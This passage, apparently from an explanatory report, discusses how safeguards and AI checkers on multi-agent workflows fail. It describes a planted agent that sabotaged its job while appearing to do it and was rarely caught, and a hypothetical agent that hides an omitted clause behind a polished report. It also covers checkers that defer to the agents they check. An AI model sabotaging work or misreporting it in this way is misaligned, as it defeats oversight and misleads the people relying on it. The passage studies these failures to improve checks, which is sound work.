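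Safeguards can also hold back good work. The repaired contract workflow escalated all 20 faulty contracts, but a workflow that escalated everything would have scored the same. A company would have to test the repaired workflow on sound contracts as well to learn how many it escalates unnecessarily. The limit that kept the memo reviewer within her capacity also meant giving up almost 65 sound memos a day.

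### When the checker makes the same mistake

Reid and colleagues warn that an AI checker, though it doesn't use up reviewers' time, can share the errors of the agents it checks or defer to them. In the trading experiment, for example, the single model reading the whole record blamed the analyst with the odd data feed in 42, 68 and 36 of the 85 runs per model in which another component was at fault. The agents had converged on the same analyst after reading one another's assessments, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think the same harmless oddity may have misled both the agents and the single model.

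Some faults also got past every kind of AI check in that experiment. When the researchers planted an agent that undermined the job it appeared to be doing, the agents questioned one another and then voted, but they identified it in only 3 of 51 runs. The single model almost never did. A contracts agent that writes a polished report but omits the decisive clause might be just as hard to spot.

A check is more reliable when it tests the work against something other than the agents' own account of it. In the EAIR experiment, the reviewing agent approved the repair to the discount workflow at the first attempt, and only the new runs showed that customers were still getting wrong emails. The equivalent check for the supplier memo would be to look for a termination clause in the customer's contract.
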